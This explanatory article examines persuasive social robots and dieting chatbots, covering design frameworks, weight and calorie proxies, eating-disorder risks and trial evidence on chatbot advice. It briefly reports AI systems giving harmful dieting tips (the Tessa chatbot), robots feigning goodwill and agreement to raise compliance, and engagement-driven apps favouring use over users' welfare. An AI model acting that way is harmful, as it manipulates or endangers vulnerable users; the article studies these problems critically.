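# Persuasive Social Robots and Dieting Chatbots: Ethical and Design Problems in Health Persuasion

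## What persuasive robots and dieting chatbots are

Persuasive technology is interactive technology designed to change what people think or do without forcing them. Engineers and health researchers have built such systems to get people to walk, remind them to take their medicine, and help them eat less or eat better. A social robot is a physically present machine whose main purpose is to interact with people socially, and a few social robots coach dieters. A dieting chatbot is a program that gives advice about food or weight in conversation, using only text or speech. It can be built for dieting, or it can be a general AI assistant that a dieter uses for that purpose. Social robots and dieting chatbots are both conversational agents, meaning systems that persuade or advise through dialogue.

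### Computers as tools, media and social actors

Much of the field's vocabulary comes from a short conference paper, *Persuasive Computers* (Fogg, 1998). It defined persuasion as "an attempt to shape, reinforce, or change behaviors, feelings, or thoughts", and a persuasive computer as an interactive technology that makes such an attempt. An attempt implies intention. A rainstorm that leads people to buy umbrellas is not persuasion because nobody intended it, though it might be if an umbrella manufacturer had caused the rain. On this account, machines have no intentions of their own, so a computer counts as persuasive only when a person intends it to persuade.

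In Fogg's account, the intention to persuade can come from a device's makers, from someone who gives it to another person, or from the user, such as someone who buys a calorie-counting device to change their own eating. He nevertheless advised researchers to concentrate on technology whose makers set out to persuade, because there the persuasive strategies are part of the product itself. Later writers often built that narrower reading into the definition. Oinas-Kukkonen and Harjumaa (2009), for instance, define persuasive technology in *Persuasive Systems Design* as technology "designed for changing" attitudes or behaviour.

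Cars and highways helped create the American suburbs, as Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander (1999) point out in *Toward an Ethics of Persuasive Technology*, but nobody invented them to persuade millions of people to commute. Without the requirement of intention, highways would count as persuasive technologies, along with nearly everything else. But knowing that someone intends to persuade tells us little about whether the persuasion is good. Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander imagine three people who all want a stranger to eat more fruit and vegetables: one wants to improve the stranger's life, one wants revenue for the family farm, and one secretly hopes the stranger will bite into something rotten. The makers of two diet apps could also have different motives, even if their apps sent identical messages.

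Fogg's other lasting idea is that computers persuade in three roles. As a tool, a computer makes some action easier. A heart rate monitor that sounds an alarm when the wearer leaves a pre-set zone helps them exercise at the right pace, and may build their confidence. As a medium, a computer supplies an experience. A museum exhibit in San Francisco let visitors make hypothetical sexual choices and see how each one changed their chance of contracting HIV. As a social actor, a computer takes part in something like a relationship, and can offer support or disapproval. A CD-ROM for children had a character called HB who encouraged them to eat fruit and vegetables and praised them when they did. Most products mix the roles, according to Fogg's later book, *Persuasive Technology* (2003). In a diet app, the calorie counter is a tool, the chart of next month's projected weight is a medium, and the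 voice that says "well done" is a social actor.

Oinas-Kukkonen and Harjumaa found this scheme too limited for people building systems. Their Persuasive Systems Design framework offers 28 design principles in four groups of seven. One group supports the user's task, as when a phone app lists sensible choices at fast food restaurants. Another covers the dialogue between system and user, including praise, rewards and reminders. A third makes the system credible, for instance by quoting a government health office, and the last uses social influence, through comparison, competition or public recognition. The framework also has seven postulates, some of which are more about ethics than engineering. Persuasion usually proceeds in small steps, so an app might first ask for some vegetables at a meal and later for half a plate, but the system should keep the overall goal clear throughout. Designers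 should also disclose their own bias. The framework rules out surveillance and conditioning as methods, and it defines persuasive systems as free of coercion and deception. This definition describes what persuasive systems ought to be, so a diet app that deceives its users can fall outside it and still be on sale.

Two terms from outside computing often appear alongside these principles. A behaviour change technique is a single identifiable component of an intervention, such as goal setting, praise or self-monitoring, and a diet coach normally combines several. A nudge is a prompt or an arrangement of choices that steers behaviour while leaving every option open, such as fruit placed at eye level in a canteen or a phone notification before lunch that the user can ignore. A fine for missing a meal log is not a nudge, because it penalises the user for one of the options.

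### A robot, a purpose-built chatbot and a general assistant

Autom, a desktop weight-loss coach, is a well-known persuasive robot. Maalouly, Rossi and Rossi (2026), in *Toward personalized persuasive social robots for behavior change in healthcare*, describe a social robot as typically combining a dialogue program with a body, sensors and a presence in the room. They use the term "conversational agent" only for the dialogue program. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *How Might Robots Change Us?*, stress the robot's resemblance to a living thing and its ability to communicate both with and without words. They think these features make robots different enough that little evidence supports applying findings from other persuasive technology to them. A result about a diet app is therefore weak evidence, at best, about a diet robot.

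Researchers built the chatbot Paola to send educational messages about diet and physical activity, check in with users every week and answer their questions. *Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Behavior Change Model for Designing Artificial Intelligence Chatbots* (Zhang, 2020) describes a small early study in which participants reported losing weight and eating better. The study only compared people before and after, so it cannot separate the chatbot's effect from the effect of joining a diet study. The simplest purpose-built chatbots follow a script, like a flow chart. The program might ask whether the user ate vegetables on at least five days this week, then give one prepared reply to "yes" and another to "no".

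The third kind, which includes ChatGPT and similar assistants, was not designed for dieting. These assistants run on a large language model (LLM), an AI model trained on large amounts of text that generates replies instead of choosing them from a script. About a third of US adults (32%) had used an AI chatbot for health information in the past year, according to KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026), and most of them wanted quick advice. Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, reports for the Pew Research Center that nearly all such users find the information helpful. Neither finding is specific to diet, and people can find an answer helpful without eating better. The Star's *Should you take nutrition advice from a chatbot?* (2026) describes people who asked chatbots to help them plan meals, with only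 partial success.

Fogg's original definition of persuasive technology includes an assistant that coaches a dieter, because the dieter supplies the intention, just as the buyer of the calorie counter did. The narrower definition excludes it because no designer set out to promote dieting. But while a calorie counter only counts, the assistant argues, encourages and reframes in ways that the user did not choose and the makers did not plan for dieters. The reason for studying makers' intentions was that products contain persuasive strategies. The assistant contains such strategies too, but its makers did not intend them to promote dieting.

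There is some evidence that LLMs use persuasive strategies without being told to. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) simulated conversations with five LLMs, all since replaced by newer models, starting from ordinary requests for information or advice on the forum site Reddit. The models had no instruction to persuade, but they used at least one persuasive technique in 7,654 of 7,657 turns, compared with 63.4% of popular human replies to the same posts. This count is broad because it includes appeals to logic, which almost every explanation contains. The difference between topics is more informative. Encouragement appeared in 53.1% of turns about mental health, compared with 19.6% overall. Conversations about weight would probably show a similar pattern, but the study did not test this, and none of its conversations concerned diet.

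Atkinson (2006), in *Captology*, a critical review of Fogg's work, suggested the word "compusuasion" for changes that computers cause without anyone intending them. A more practical response is to ask who is responsible for those changes. Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander hold the creators of a persuasive technology responsible for every reasonably predictable outcome of its use, including unintended ones. They had purpose-built systems in mind. If the principle extends to general assistants, it covers dieting advice, because so many people ask chatbots about their health that makers can reasonably predict their chatbots will give it.

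### What the makers can check beforehand

A scripted system selects from sentences that people wrote in advance, while a generative system composes new ones. The difference matters most before release, when a reviewer can read everything a scripted system might say. For example, a scripted check-in with ten questions, three possible answers to each, and one prepared reply per answer has 59,049 possible routes (3^10) but only forty pieces of text, which a dietitian can read in an afternoon. The dietitian still cannot check who will use it. Congratulations on losing two kilos suit one user and harm another, and both will receive the same message unless the script's writers include a question that distinguishes them.

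Nobody can read a generative system's replies beforehand, because the system writes them only after the user has typed something. Its makers can give the model instructions, train it on good examples, block certain outputs and test it on sample conversations, but testing can only estimate how often it gives bad advice, not guarantee that it never will. If 1,000 realistic test conversations turn up no dangerous advice, the usual statistical conclusion, at 95% confidence, is that the true rate is below about 3 in 1,000, so a million real conversations could still include some 3,000 bad ones. Zhang's warning that language models could make errors that violate common sense was about BERT and GPT-2. Models have improved enormously since then, but a dietitian still cannot approve their replies in advance.

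However, generative systems can respond better to a user's circumstances. If a user writes that she skipped lunch because of a funeral, a generative system can reply about the funeral, while a script would probably record a missed meal. Designers also combine the two approaches by adding generated replies to a script. They did this with Tessa, an eating-disorder chatbot that ended up giving dieting tips.

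### A diet coach in five steps

Suppose Dana opens a diet coach on her phone and types that she is tired all the time and would like to lose some weight before the summer. The program sets a goal of losing half a kilo a week for ten weeks and asks her to log her dinner every evening. Dana accepts. The goal leaves out her tiredness because the app has no measure for it. A user's goals can also change with use. Oinas-Kukkonen and Harjumaa describe a pedometer owner who starts out curious about steps and becomes more interested in burning calories, and they want systems to adapt to such changes.

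The coach also uses social cues. It greets Dana by name, apologises for asking so many questions and calls the two of them a team. According to Fogg, cues such as greetings and apologies lead people to respond to a computer as a social actor. A robot could add physical cues, such as a nod or a glance.

On Wednesday Dana does not log her dinner, and the program has to choose a message. It could send a fact about late snacking, compare her with other users, or praise her for Monday and Tuesday. It sends the praise because she answered quickly the last time it praised her. Maalouly and colleagues propose a more elaborate version of this step for robots and chatbots in healthcare. Designers start with a psychological theory of behaviour, which sets the aim of the conversation. They then build a model of the user from a short questionnaire or past interactions, and the system generates wording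 that fits both the theory and the user. One such theory divides people by how ready they are to change, so a user who has not yet considered a new diet would get a different conversation from one who started last month.

Dana logs her dinner after the praise, so the praise comes again on Thursday and then most evenings for nine weeks. By then she may look forward to it, have stopped reading it, or find it annoying. Timing also matters. Oinas-Kukkonen and Harjumaa mention a blood pressure reminder that arrives while the user is giving a presentation.

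After ten weeks, Dana has lost four of the five kilos and logged 61 of 70 dinners. The app measures its success by these figures, so its makers have it praise the next user like her too. Fogg recommended judging persuasive computers by behaviour change, partly because researchers can measure it without relying on what people report about themselves. That is a good reason, and he also wanted researchers to look for unintended side effects. But Dana's record doesn't show whether she is still tired or has begun to dread dinner.

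The makers of a purpose-built robot or chatbot settle much of this sequence in advance. But with a general assistant, Dana sets the goal in her own words, the model composes the message, and quite possibly nobody measures how her diet went.

Three problems arise. First, the social cues and the choice of message may work by bypassing Dana's judgement or exploiting weaknesses in it, which is roughly what manipulation means, though the exact definition is disputed. Second, months of similar prompts may lose their effect, provoke resistance or leave her reliant on the coach. Third, the system's targets, kilos lost and log entries made, may not match her welfare, meaning how well her life goes, including her physical and mental health and her own considered aims.

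## How a health aim becomes a number to pursue

Dana's diet coach had to have goals it could check every evening, so it turned her request into losing half a kilo a week and logging one dinner a day. Every automated coach has to do something similar, because no sensor measures "healthier". Designers choose a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what the user wants, and use reminders and praise to change it.

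Weight, calories, steps and days logged are common targets, and some track health more closely than others. Weight affects the risk of several diseases, but a bathroom scale doesn't distinguish fat from muscle or water. A calorie total tracks health less closely because it leaves out what else the food contains. *A Smartphone App to Improve Intuitive Eating and Diet Quality* (2026) points out that people can run short of vitamins and minerals on a diet with plenty of calories. Step counts leave out exercise such as swimming. Days logged show only how often the user recorded something in the app, regardless of how well they ate.

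Designers still have good reasons to ask users to count. *Perceptions of Dietary mHealth Apps Among Adolescents* (2026) cites an analysis of 122 diet and exercise programmes in which self-monitoring explained more of the variation in results than any other behaviour change technique. It also cites a review that found calorie counters in 20 of 28 nutrition apps. But it warns that counting can lead people to focus on numerical targets instead of hunger and fullness.

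When a program pursues a number, three problems can arise. The number can improve while health does not, as when a dieter loses two kilos of water. Health can improve while the person's welfare gets worse, as when someone's blood pressure improves but they stop eating with friends. And the provider, meaning the company or institution that runs the system, may want the user to continue when they would be better off stopping. Each problem takes different evidence to detect. A blood test can show that losing weight hasn't improved someone's health, but it can't show that they dread dinner or why a company sends them notifications in the evening.

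### Two users with the same score

Martin and Ines are invented users of a badly designed diet app. Martin has obesity. Ines is underweight and has a history of restriction, or deliberately eating too little. The app gives them the same target, to eat 20% less than their bodies need, and both meet it exactly.

Let *d* be the percentage by which a user's intake falls short of their energy need. The app's score is *S* = 5*d*, for values of *d* from 0 to 20, so a user who meets the target gets 100. Welfare has more parts. A very simple version adds up the effects on physical health, mental health and the user's own considered aims:

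*W* = *hd* + *md* + *ad*

Here *h*, *m* and *a* are the amounts each percentage point of shortfall adds to or subtracts from each part of a person's life. They vary from person to person, and the values below are made up, so only their signs and rough sizes matter.

| | Martin | Ines |
|---|---|---|
| Shortfall, *d* | 20 | 20 |
| **App's score, *S* = 5*d*** | **100** | **100** |
| Physical health, *hd* | +6 | −6 |
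| Mental health, *md* | −1 | −6 |
| Own considered aims, *ad* | +2 | −2 |
| **Welfare, *W*** | **+7** | **−14** |

Martin finds logging tedious, which is a minor burden, but he is getting healthier and he wanted to lose weight. Ines may say that she wants to lose weight too. But when she thought it over during her recovery, she wanted to stop planning her days around food, and the app is moving her further from that goal.

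The two formulas also differ in direction. Each extra point of shortfall adds 5 to both scores, but it adds 0.35 to Martin's welfare and takes 0.7 from Ines's. Anything that makes the app more persuasive therefore helps him and hurts her. (Real bodies are not linear, and a large or long enough shortfall would harm Martin as well.)

The signs in the table are realistic. *Calorie tracking and energy balance* (2026) notes that prolonged energy imbalance carries health risks in either direction. *Eating Disorders In weight-related Therapy (EDIT) Collaboration* (2023) reports that dietary restraint, the effort to limit what one eats, is associated with symptoms of binge eating and bulimia in some people but may allow better weight and heart health in others. This may be partly because some people restrain themselves flexibly, eating smaller amounts of most things, while others follow rigid all-or-nothing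 rules, though both could have the same daily total.

With nine Martins for every Ines, the mean score is 100 and mean welfare is +4.9, so the app would look like a success in a trial that reported only means, despite the harm to Ines. The app could ask about weight and past eating problems and refuse to give Ines the target. This would prevent much of the harm if she answered truthfully, but it would not show how Martin feels about his evenings.

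### Ideal weight as a target

The best-known attack on weight as a goal for persuasive technology is a satire. *Fit4Life* (Purpura and colleagues, 2011) presents a design for a system that promotes healthy behaviour and ideal weight, based on the Persuasive Systems Design framework of Oinas-Kukkonen and Harjumaa. The paper is a work of critical design, a scenario meant to provoke thought about the values and politics of persuasive computing. *Persuasive Technology For Human Development* (2017), a review of the field, instead lists Fit4Life as an iPhone application for fighting obesity in America, with a calorie counter, an earphone through which the system talks to the user, a heart rate monitor and a metabolism sensor worn on the toe.

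The reviewers' mistake is understandable, and it supports the satire's argument. Fit4Life follows a respected design method and ends up with a device that monitors a person from ear to toe. Design principles include no rule for when to stop, because they concern how to pursue a target that was set elsewhere. Fit4Life takes its target from public health. It aims to reduce obesity in society by correcting individuals one meal at a time. Food prices and working hours also affect what people eat, but an app can't change those, so the design leaves them out.

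Calling a weight "ideal" is also a problem because population data can show at what weights people tend to live longest, but not how much a particular person should give up to reach such a weight. The data can't show, for example, that someone is wrong to prefer eating her mother's cooking every Sunday to losing three more kilos.

Later work suggests that the complaint still applies. *Reflective Computing* (2026) treats Fit4Life as embodying the failings of persuasive technology, and objects that designers choose the target behaviour that defines success. Of the 20 persuasive systems it examined, 11 also set the pace. It proposes replacing target behaviours with questions that let people choose their own direction. A coach of that kind might have asked Dana what she would do with more energy, and would then have taken her tiredness into account. But open questions provide no way to check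 whether the coaching worked, and someone newly diagnosed with diabetes may well want a target.

Weight can also be defended as a target. For many people with obesity, losing weight lowers blood pressure and blood sugar and reduces the risk of type 2 diabetes. It is also often the user's own aim. Dana asked for it, and people pay for programmes that offer it. A designer who replaced her goal with a more wholesome one without telling her would be deciding for her what her life should be about, which is what the critics of Fit4Life object to.

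The reply is right about Martin, but it doesn't cover everyone who asks. It defends weight as a target only for people whose health would improve at a lower weight and who would still want to lose it after considering the downsides. *Two ethical concerns about the use of persuasive technology for vulnerable people* (2019) gives the hypothetical example of Elisa, a woman in her early twenties with exercise bulimia, an illness that compels her to exercise excessively to burn off calories. She uses MyFitnessPal, a popular calorie-counting app in which users set their own weight and nutrient goals. Her self-worth depends heavily on what others think of her, and she believes they will accept her only if she meets certain beauty ideals. Her goal is her own in that she entered it herself, but her illness probably influenced it heavily.

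### Calorie trackers and disordered eating

*Associations Between the Use of Fitness and Diet Tracking Technology* (Moody, Ross and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 27 studies of disordered eating, with 10,584 participants in total. Disordered eating is a broader category than eating disorders and includes fasting, bingeing, purging and preoccupation with weight, with or without a diagnosis. Seven of the eight surveys that measured overall disordered eating at a single point in time found more of it among people who used trackers. The eighth surveyed athletes. In one survey of 1,357 people, those who had ever used a calorie-tracking app scored almost one standard deviation higher than those who had not, a large difference.

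Surveys like these can't show whether tracking leads to disordered eating or people with disordered eating take up tracking. A Canadian study in the review offers some evidence for the second, since people with an eating disorder diagnosis had about five times the odds of having tracked their activity in the past year. The reason for tracking also seems to matter. People who counted calories to change their weight or shape had clearly worse scores than people who counted for their health.

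Some patients, though, blame the apps. *Calorie tracking and energy balance* cites a clinical sample in which 73% of MyFitnessPal users with eating disorders said the app had helped, at least in part, to maintain their symptoms. In *Effects of diet and fitness apps on eating disorder behaviours* (Eikey, 2021), 24 women said the apps put numbers on everything, encouraged overuse and gave certain kinds of feedback that made symptoms worse. *A systematic search and review focusing on the influence of health-tracking technologies* (Wallace et al., 2025) found two studies in which users followed the app's calorie limit without question. Patients are well placed to notice what triggers a bad week, but they can't know how they would have fared without the app, since people with eating disorders counted calories long before smartphones.

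A randomised controlled trial avoids that problem by using chance to decide who tracks and who doesn't. Moody and colleagues found three such trials, and none showed harm. In *Self-monitoring has no adverse effect on disordered eating*, Jospe, Brown and colleagues (2018) gave diet and exercise advice to 250 adults in New Zealand who had overweight or obesity and wanted to lose weight. Four groups also either used MyFitnessPal, weighed themselves daily, recorded their hunger, or had a short monthly weigh-in and chat with staff, while a control group had no extra monitoring. After 12 months, the app group scored 0.03 points better than the control group on a standard eating disorder questionnaire scored from 0 to 6 (95% confidence interval 0.40 points better to 0.34 points worse). Scores in this trial had a standard deviation of about one point, so the result fits poorly with the app causing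 the whole difference found in surveys. The trial could have missed a smaller effect, because only 36 people in the app group and 35 in the control group completed the final questionnaire, and many participants had not monitored themselves as instructed.

*Introducing Dietary Self-Monitoring to Undergraduate Women via a Calorie Counting App* (Hahn, Kaciroti and colleagues, 2021) is the closest test of the worry about young women. It assigned students who were not already tracking their food to use MyFitnessPal for a month or carry on as before, and found no difference in fasting, binge eating or compulsive exercise. But *Social media use and weight bias internalization*, a later paper using data from the same trial, explains that the trial excluded anyone with a past or present eating disorder or a high risk score, so the absence of harm may reflect who took part. In the third trial, students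 who wore a Fitbit for ten days reported less binge eating than those who did not, though ten days is very short and a Fitbit mainly tracks activity.

The experiments covered adults in a weight-loss programme and students, including a group chosen for being at low risk, so most participants were like Martin. None of the three trials set out to recruit people with eating disorders, and an ethics committee would probably not let researchers assign calorie counting to them. The patients' accounts and the null results could both be accurate if tracking is harmless for most users but bad for a minority whom the trials left out. That is the most plausible reading of the evidence, but nobody has tested it directly.

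How an app prompts people may also matter. *Mobile weight self-monitoring adherence and eating behavior changes* (2025) analysed a year-long trial in which people monitored their weight with a limited number of unobtrusive reminders. Self-monitoring was associated with healthier eating over time and did not appear to contribute to disordered eating. The people who kept monitoring may have been doing better anyway, and recording a weight is less intrusive than recording every meal.

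### Advice that people follow

Whereas the tracker trials looked for harm, *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of whether people act on a chatbot's advice and whether they are better off afterwards. The researchers, mainly at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, studied 2,302 adults broadly representative of the UK population. Each participant picked health, careers or relationships, answered some questions about that topic, and then talked for 20 minutes with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model since replaced by newer ones.

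The researchers randomly assigned participants to nine groups. In eight of them, the model discussed the participant's chosen problem. These groups differed in whether the model's instructions stressed safety, whether they asked for concrete steps, and whether the model received the participant's personal details. The ninth group talked to the same model about hobbies or interests. Everyone answered questionnaires on mood, depression, anxiety, sleep and general well-being before the conversation, right after it, and two to three weeks later. About 95% returned for the last round.

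By then, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice, as did 59.5% of those who had talked about hobbies, which the model also gave advice on. People who discussed health were more likely to follow advice (73.0%) than people who discussed careers (64.8%). Giving the model personal details raised the share who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. Participants followed consequential advice about as often as trivial advice, and even among those who rated their problem as very severe, 62% said they had followed it.

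Well-being, which the researchers measured by combining the questionnaires into one score, did not follow the same pattern. Straight after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored slightly lower than people who had discussed a hobby, and two to three weeks later the two groups did not differ. Within the advised groups, people who followed the advice improved more than people who ignored it, but the same was true in the hobby group, so the followers may simply have been more motivated. Symptoms of depression or anxiety got clearly worse in roughly 6 to 8% of people in every condition, so the averages did not hide an obvious group of people who had been harmed.

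A company could advertise that "three quarters of users follow our advice", but this would be little evidence that users were better off. Compared with the hobby group, reported compliance was 16 percentage points higher among people who discussed a real problem, but their well-being was not detectably better two to three weeks later.

The compliance figure is uncertain because participants reported their own behavior and nobody checked it. A man who resolved to cook more and did so twice might reasonably answer yes, and others may have said yes because they thought the researchers hoped for it. The well-being scores are also self-reported, and they are general, so they may miss some benefits. Eating less salt, for example, could do someone a lot of good over ten years without changing how he sleeps or feels this month.

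A single session can't answer the most important questions about dieting, such as whether people who consult a chatbot every day come to rely on it, get better at managing their own meals, or grow tired of it. The control group had a pleasant conversation with the same model, so the trial compared advice with chat rather than with no chatbot at all. The participants were not patients, and a second AI model screened every reply and had the harmful ones regenerated. Without the screening, 22 people would have received at least one potentially harmful message. That small number is weak evidence about the risk of unsafe diet advice to people who are already ill.

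### Seven weeks with a nutrition chatbot

Li, Balloccu and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Can't Help*, tested a longer intervention that dealt only with food. One group of 26 used a scripted Telegram chatbot that read their MyFitnessPal diaries and sent back summaries. For a second group of 27, a small LLM reworded the scripted messages to make them less repetitive. A third group of 28 had the rewording plus a counselling feature. Users could type in a difficulty, such as eating more under stress, and a specially trained model would restate it, offer comfort, point out something positive and then ask whether they wanted a suggestion. Of the 87 people who began, 81 completed the seven weeks.

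Before the trial, outside raters preferred the LLM's reworded messages about 65% of the time and found them more natural 72% of the time. During the trial, Li and colleagues measured how far each participant's diet was from their goals for energy and five nutrients, and gave participants a weekly questionnaire about positive and negative emotions.

Neither measure showed a consistent benefit. The average distance from the energy goal fell from 26.7% to 23.4% in the counselling group and from 22.0% to 21.3% in the scripted group. For sugar, the counselling group moved away from its goal while the scripted group moved closer. Of 18 comparisons, covering three pairs of groups on six dietary measures, one was statistically significant, for carbohydrates, which is about as many as chance alone would produce. Average positive emotion in the counselling group was 14.3 in both the first and last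 weeks. It rose by about two points in the group with reworded messages, but that change was not statistically significant.

The trial had fewer than thirty people in each group, so it could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The model was small even for 2024, and the counselling feature had no access to the user's food diary, so its suggestions were often generic. Every group also had some kind of chatbot. The trial therefore gives good reason to doubt that more natural wording alone improves anyone's diet, but much less reason to doubt that a current model with access to the diary could help.

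The main outcome was also a proxy. Li and colleagues measured absolute distance from goals supplied by MyFitnessPal and did not report weight or any medical measure. Their measure treats eating 20% over the goal and 20% under it as equally bad. That is better than a score that only rewards eating less, but it still depends on the goal being right for the person. The chatbot also checked each morning for implausible diary entries. If someone had recorded less than half of their energy goal, it asked them to review the diary in case they had forgotten something. Usually they probably had, but an entry like that from Ines might be accurate, and then her low intake would be the problem that needed attention.

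Among people trying to lose weight, the counselling group improved more than the other groups on several goals, especially energy and protein, but among people trying to gain weight it did worse on most nutrients. These subgroups were tiny, so the pattern could be noise, though it would also be consistent with the supportive messages suiting one kind of dieter better than another.

### What a provider gains from continued use

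One result in Li and colleagues' trial did favour the full chatbot, which included counselling. Its users were active on significantly more days than users of the scripted version, averaging 5.1 days against 4.4 by the last week. The chatbot offered them counselling every Friday, which probably accounts for part of the difference, and all participants received vouchers for taking part. A company that judged the versions by days of use would still have chosen the full one, although it had not improved mood and had not consistently improved diet.

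Companies have financial reasons to judge an app by how much people use it. A subscription app earns money while people keep paying, and an app that carries advertising earns more when people open it more often. The company therefore loses revenue when a user reaches a sensible weight, learns to cook and deletes the app, even though this is a good outcome for the user. If the software also learns from a reward signal based on use, it can come to favour messages that bring people back without anyone having decided that it should.

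Continued use is still often good for the user. An app can't help people who don't open it, which is why Li and colleagues counted engagement among their outcomes. People with diabetes may have to watch what they eat for the rest of their lives. Customers who get nothing from a diet coach tend to leave, so a provider has some commercial reason to be useful.

The two interests conflict most sharply over users like Ines. Suppose Martin logs his meals on 22 days of the month and Ines logs hers on all 30, because she feels anxious when she skips a day. A dashboard that ranks users by days logged will put her at the top. Two studies in Moody and colleagues' review suggest that such cases are plausible. In a 12-week weight-loss trial, people with more severe binge eating at the start later monitored their weight and food more, and in the survey of 1,357 people, longer use of calorie-tracking apps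 was associated with somewhat more disordered eating. Both correlations were weak. Moody and colleagues also note concerns that reminders and game-like features encourage longer and more intense use. None of these studies examined companies' revenue or internal targets, so they can't show how often a provider knowingly puts use ahead of a user's health.

Changing who pays would change the provider's incentive but not remove the problem. If an employer or insurer paid the provider for each customer who lost 5% of their body weight, the provider would have no reason to keep Martin logging forever. But it would have a reason to enrol people who lose weight easily, including some who don't need to lose any.

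## How a robot's presence and a chatbot's warmth add influence

The greetings and apologies from Dana's diet coach did not change its advice. But people often do things for a person that they would not do for a calorie counter, and a machine that gives social cues like these through its body, voice or wording can gain some of a person's influence.

*Designing Persuasive Social Robots for Health Behavior Change* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 39 studies of robots that encouraged healthier behaviour, including 22 on physical activity and nine on food or drink. The review sorts the robots' strategies into four families. In coaching strategies, the robot tells people what to do and how well they are doing it. In counselling strategies, it asks questions that help people find their own reasons to change. Social influence strategies draw on authority, norms or a sense of obligation.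 Persuasion-enhancing strategies, such as eye contact, a joke or the user's name, would persuade nobody alone but may strengthen another message.

Most of the robots acted as cheerful coaches. Twenty studies used praise and two used criticism. Only three used counselling, in which a robot might ask what worries someone about carrying on as they are. Self-monitoring, which is prominent in diet apps, appeared in just two studies, probably because many robots have no screen for keeping a log. Xu and colleagues counted these techniques but did not assess their effectiveness, because the studies differed too much in their aims, measures and designs. Evidence of effectiveness therefore has to come from individual experiments.

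Several researchers use the Elaboration Likelihood Model, a psychological theory of persuasion, to explain how social cues influence people. In this model, people sometimes weigh the arguments in a message and sometimes go by cues around it, such as whether the speaker seems likeable or qualified. They rely more on the cues when they have little motivation or ability to think the message through, as is probably true of someone who has been logging meals for weeks.

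### Physical presence

A robot in the room is harder to ignore than a notification, and people may take advice more seriously from something that seems to be there with them. A robot can also show people what to do, as robots did in 13 of the 39 studies. Schneider and Kummert, in *Exercising with a Humanoid Companion is More Effective than Exercising Alone*, had 56 people do five isometric exercises, which involve holding a position under strain. People did them alone, with a robot that gave instructions, or with a robot that exercised alongside them, and they kept going longest with the robot that exercised. The instructing robot was in the room too, so presence alone can't explain why people lasted longer with the exercising one.

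Xu and colleagues say in the introduction to their review that people comply more with physical robots than with agents that have no body. Liu, Tetteroo and Markopoulos (2022) are more cautious in *A Systematic Review of Experimental Work on Persuasive Social Robots*. They reviewed 60 studies, most of them not about health, and found that robots generally had more influence than pamphlets, phones and machines without social features. The results were mixed when robots were compared with virtual agents, which are animated characters on a screen, or with human persuaders.

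Comparing a robot with a virtual agent is a fairer test of what a body adds than comparing it with a pamphlet. Unlike a pamphlet, a robot has a voice, a face and the ability to respond as well as a body, and any of these could explain why people comply with it more. An animated character that speaks the same words in the same voice lacks only the body. However, the evidence is weakest for the comparison between robots and virtual agents.

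Neither review gives an average size for the robot's advantage. Over half of the studies in Liu and colleagues' review had fewer than 20 participants, too few to measure a modest difference precisely. Most took place in laboratories where a hidden experimenter operated the robot, so participants were partly responding to a person's timing.

Novelty could account for some or all of the advantage, since most people carry a phone but have never spoken to a robot. In Xu and colleagues' review, 14 of the 18 laboratory studies and 11 of the 20 field studies had a single interaction, and the reviewers warn that such designs make it hard to tell persuasion from a novelty effect. A better test would give one group a robot and another the same coach on a screen, then see whether the gap remained once both were familiar. One study came fairly close, comparing a robot with a virtual agent over 14 daily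 exercise sessions in people's homes. The longest study covered 119 sessions of cardiac rehabilitation, but its comparison group had no robot, so it can't show whether a robot persuades better than a screen. The evidence supports the claim that a robot often gets more compliance than a pamphlet or a phone at a first meeting, which is narrower than the usual claim.

### Gaze and gesture

Eye contact shows people that the robot is addressing them, and a gesture directs their attention to something. In one study in the 2026 review, a robot gestured towards a glass of water as it suggested having a drink. Liu and colleagues found that interactive cues generally made robots more persuasive, but gestures had only marginal effects. Two studies in their review found that speech and nonverbal cues together produced more compliance than either alone.

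Designers usually combine such cues. In a study of children's eating, the robot moved closer, gestured and made eye contact while it encouraged them to eat fruit and vegetables. Before and after the children met the robot, the researchers asked them to promise to eat a certain number of portions, and checked whether the number rose. A bigger promise shows that the robot influenced the children during the session, but it is poor evidence of what they will eat later, especially when a child makes the promise while the robot is looking at them.

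### Claimed expertise and displayed goodwill

People have good reason to listen to experts, and six studies in the 2026 review gave the robot authority by describing it as an expert or having it cite research. *Effective Persuasion Strategies for Socially Assistive Robots* (Winkle, Lemaignan and colleagues, 2019) compared a claim of expertise with two friendlier approaches. Pepper, a humanoid robot 1.2 metres tall, asked 92 people to repeat a wrist exercise for as long as they liked.

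Before the exercise, the robot asked each person three questions. In the expertise group, it said that physiotherapists had programmed it and gave facts about tennis elbow. In the goodwill group, it asked how people felt about the session and tailored its responses to their answers, with sympathetic replies for those who were reluctant. In the similarity group, it asked about their exercise preferences, such as indoors or outdoors, and claimed to share them all. In the control group, it talked about the weather, local transport and its own height. The robot then gave everyone the same instructions and encouragement.

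Goodwill and similarity significantly increased the number of wrist turns, but claimed expertise did not. This is an awkward result for anyone who wants people to follow advice for good reasons. If physiotherapists really did program a robot, that is some reason to trust its exercises. Its hope that the user will enjoy the session is no reason at all, and its agreement about the outdoors is worse, because it would have agreed with the opposite answer too. (Whether such simulated care and agreement deceive people is a question about manipulation.)

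Participants did not rate the friendlier robots as more credible or likeable, and their ratings did not predict how much they exercised. Winkle and colleagues suspect that questionnaires measure perceptions of robots badly. The cues may instead have affected people without changing their opinion of the robot. If so, asking users would not tell a company whether a cue had influenced them.

Authority may even make a robot less persuasive. In *Persuasive robots should avoid authority*, Saunderson and Nejat (2021) varied whether a robot acted as a peer or as someone in charge, and whether it controlled monetary rewards and penalties. The robots with less authority were more persuasive, according to University of Toronto Engineering's *Humanoid robots that behave with less authority are more persuasive*. Saunderson says this could matter when a robot asks someone to take their medication, which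 can easily sound like an order.

### Praise and scolding

Praise is meant to make an action more rewarding and to strengthen people's belief that they can do it. Praise such as "You are doing great" was the most common form of feedback in Xu and colleagues' review. But people learn little from praise they get no matter what they do, and they may notice this.

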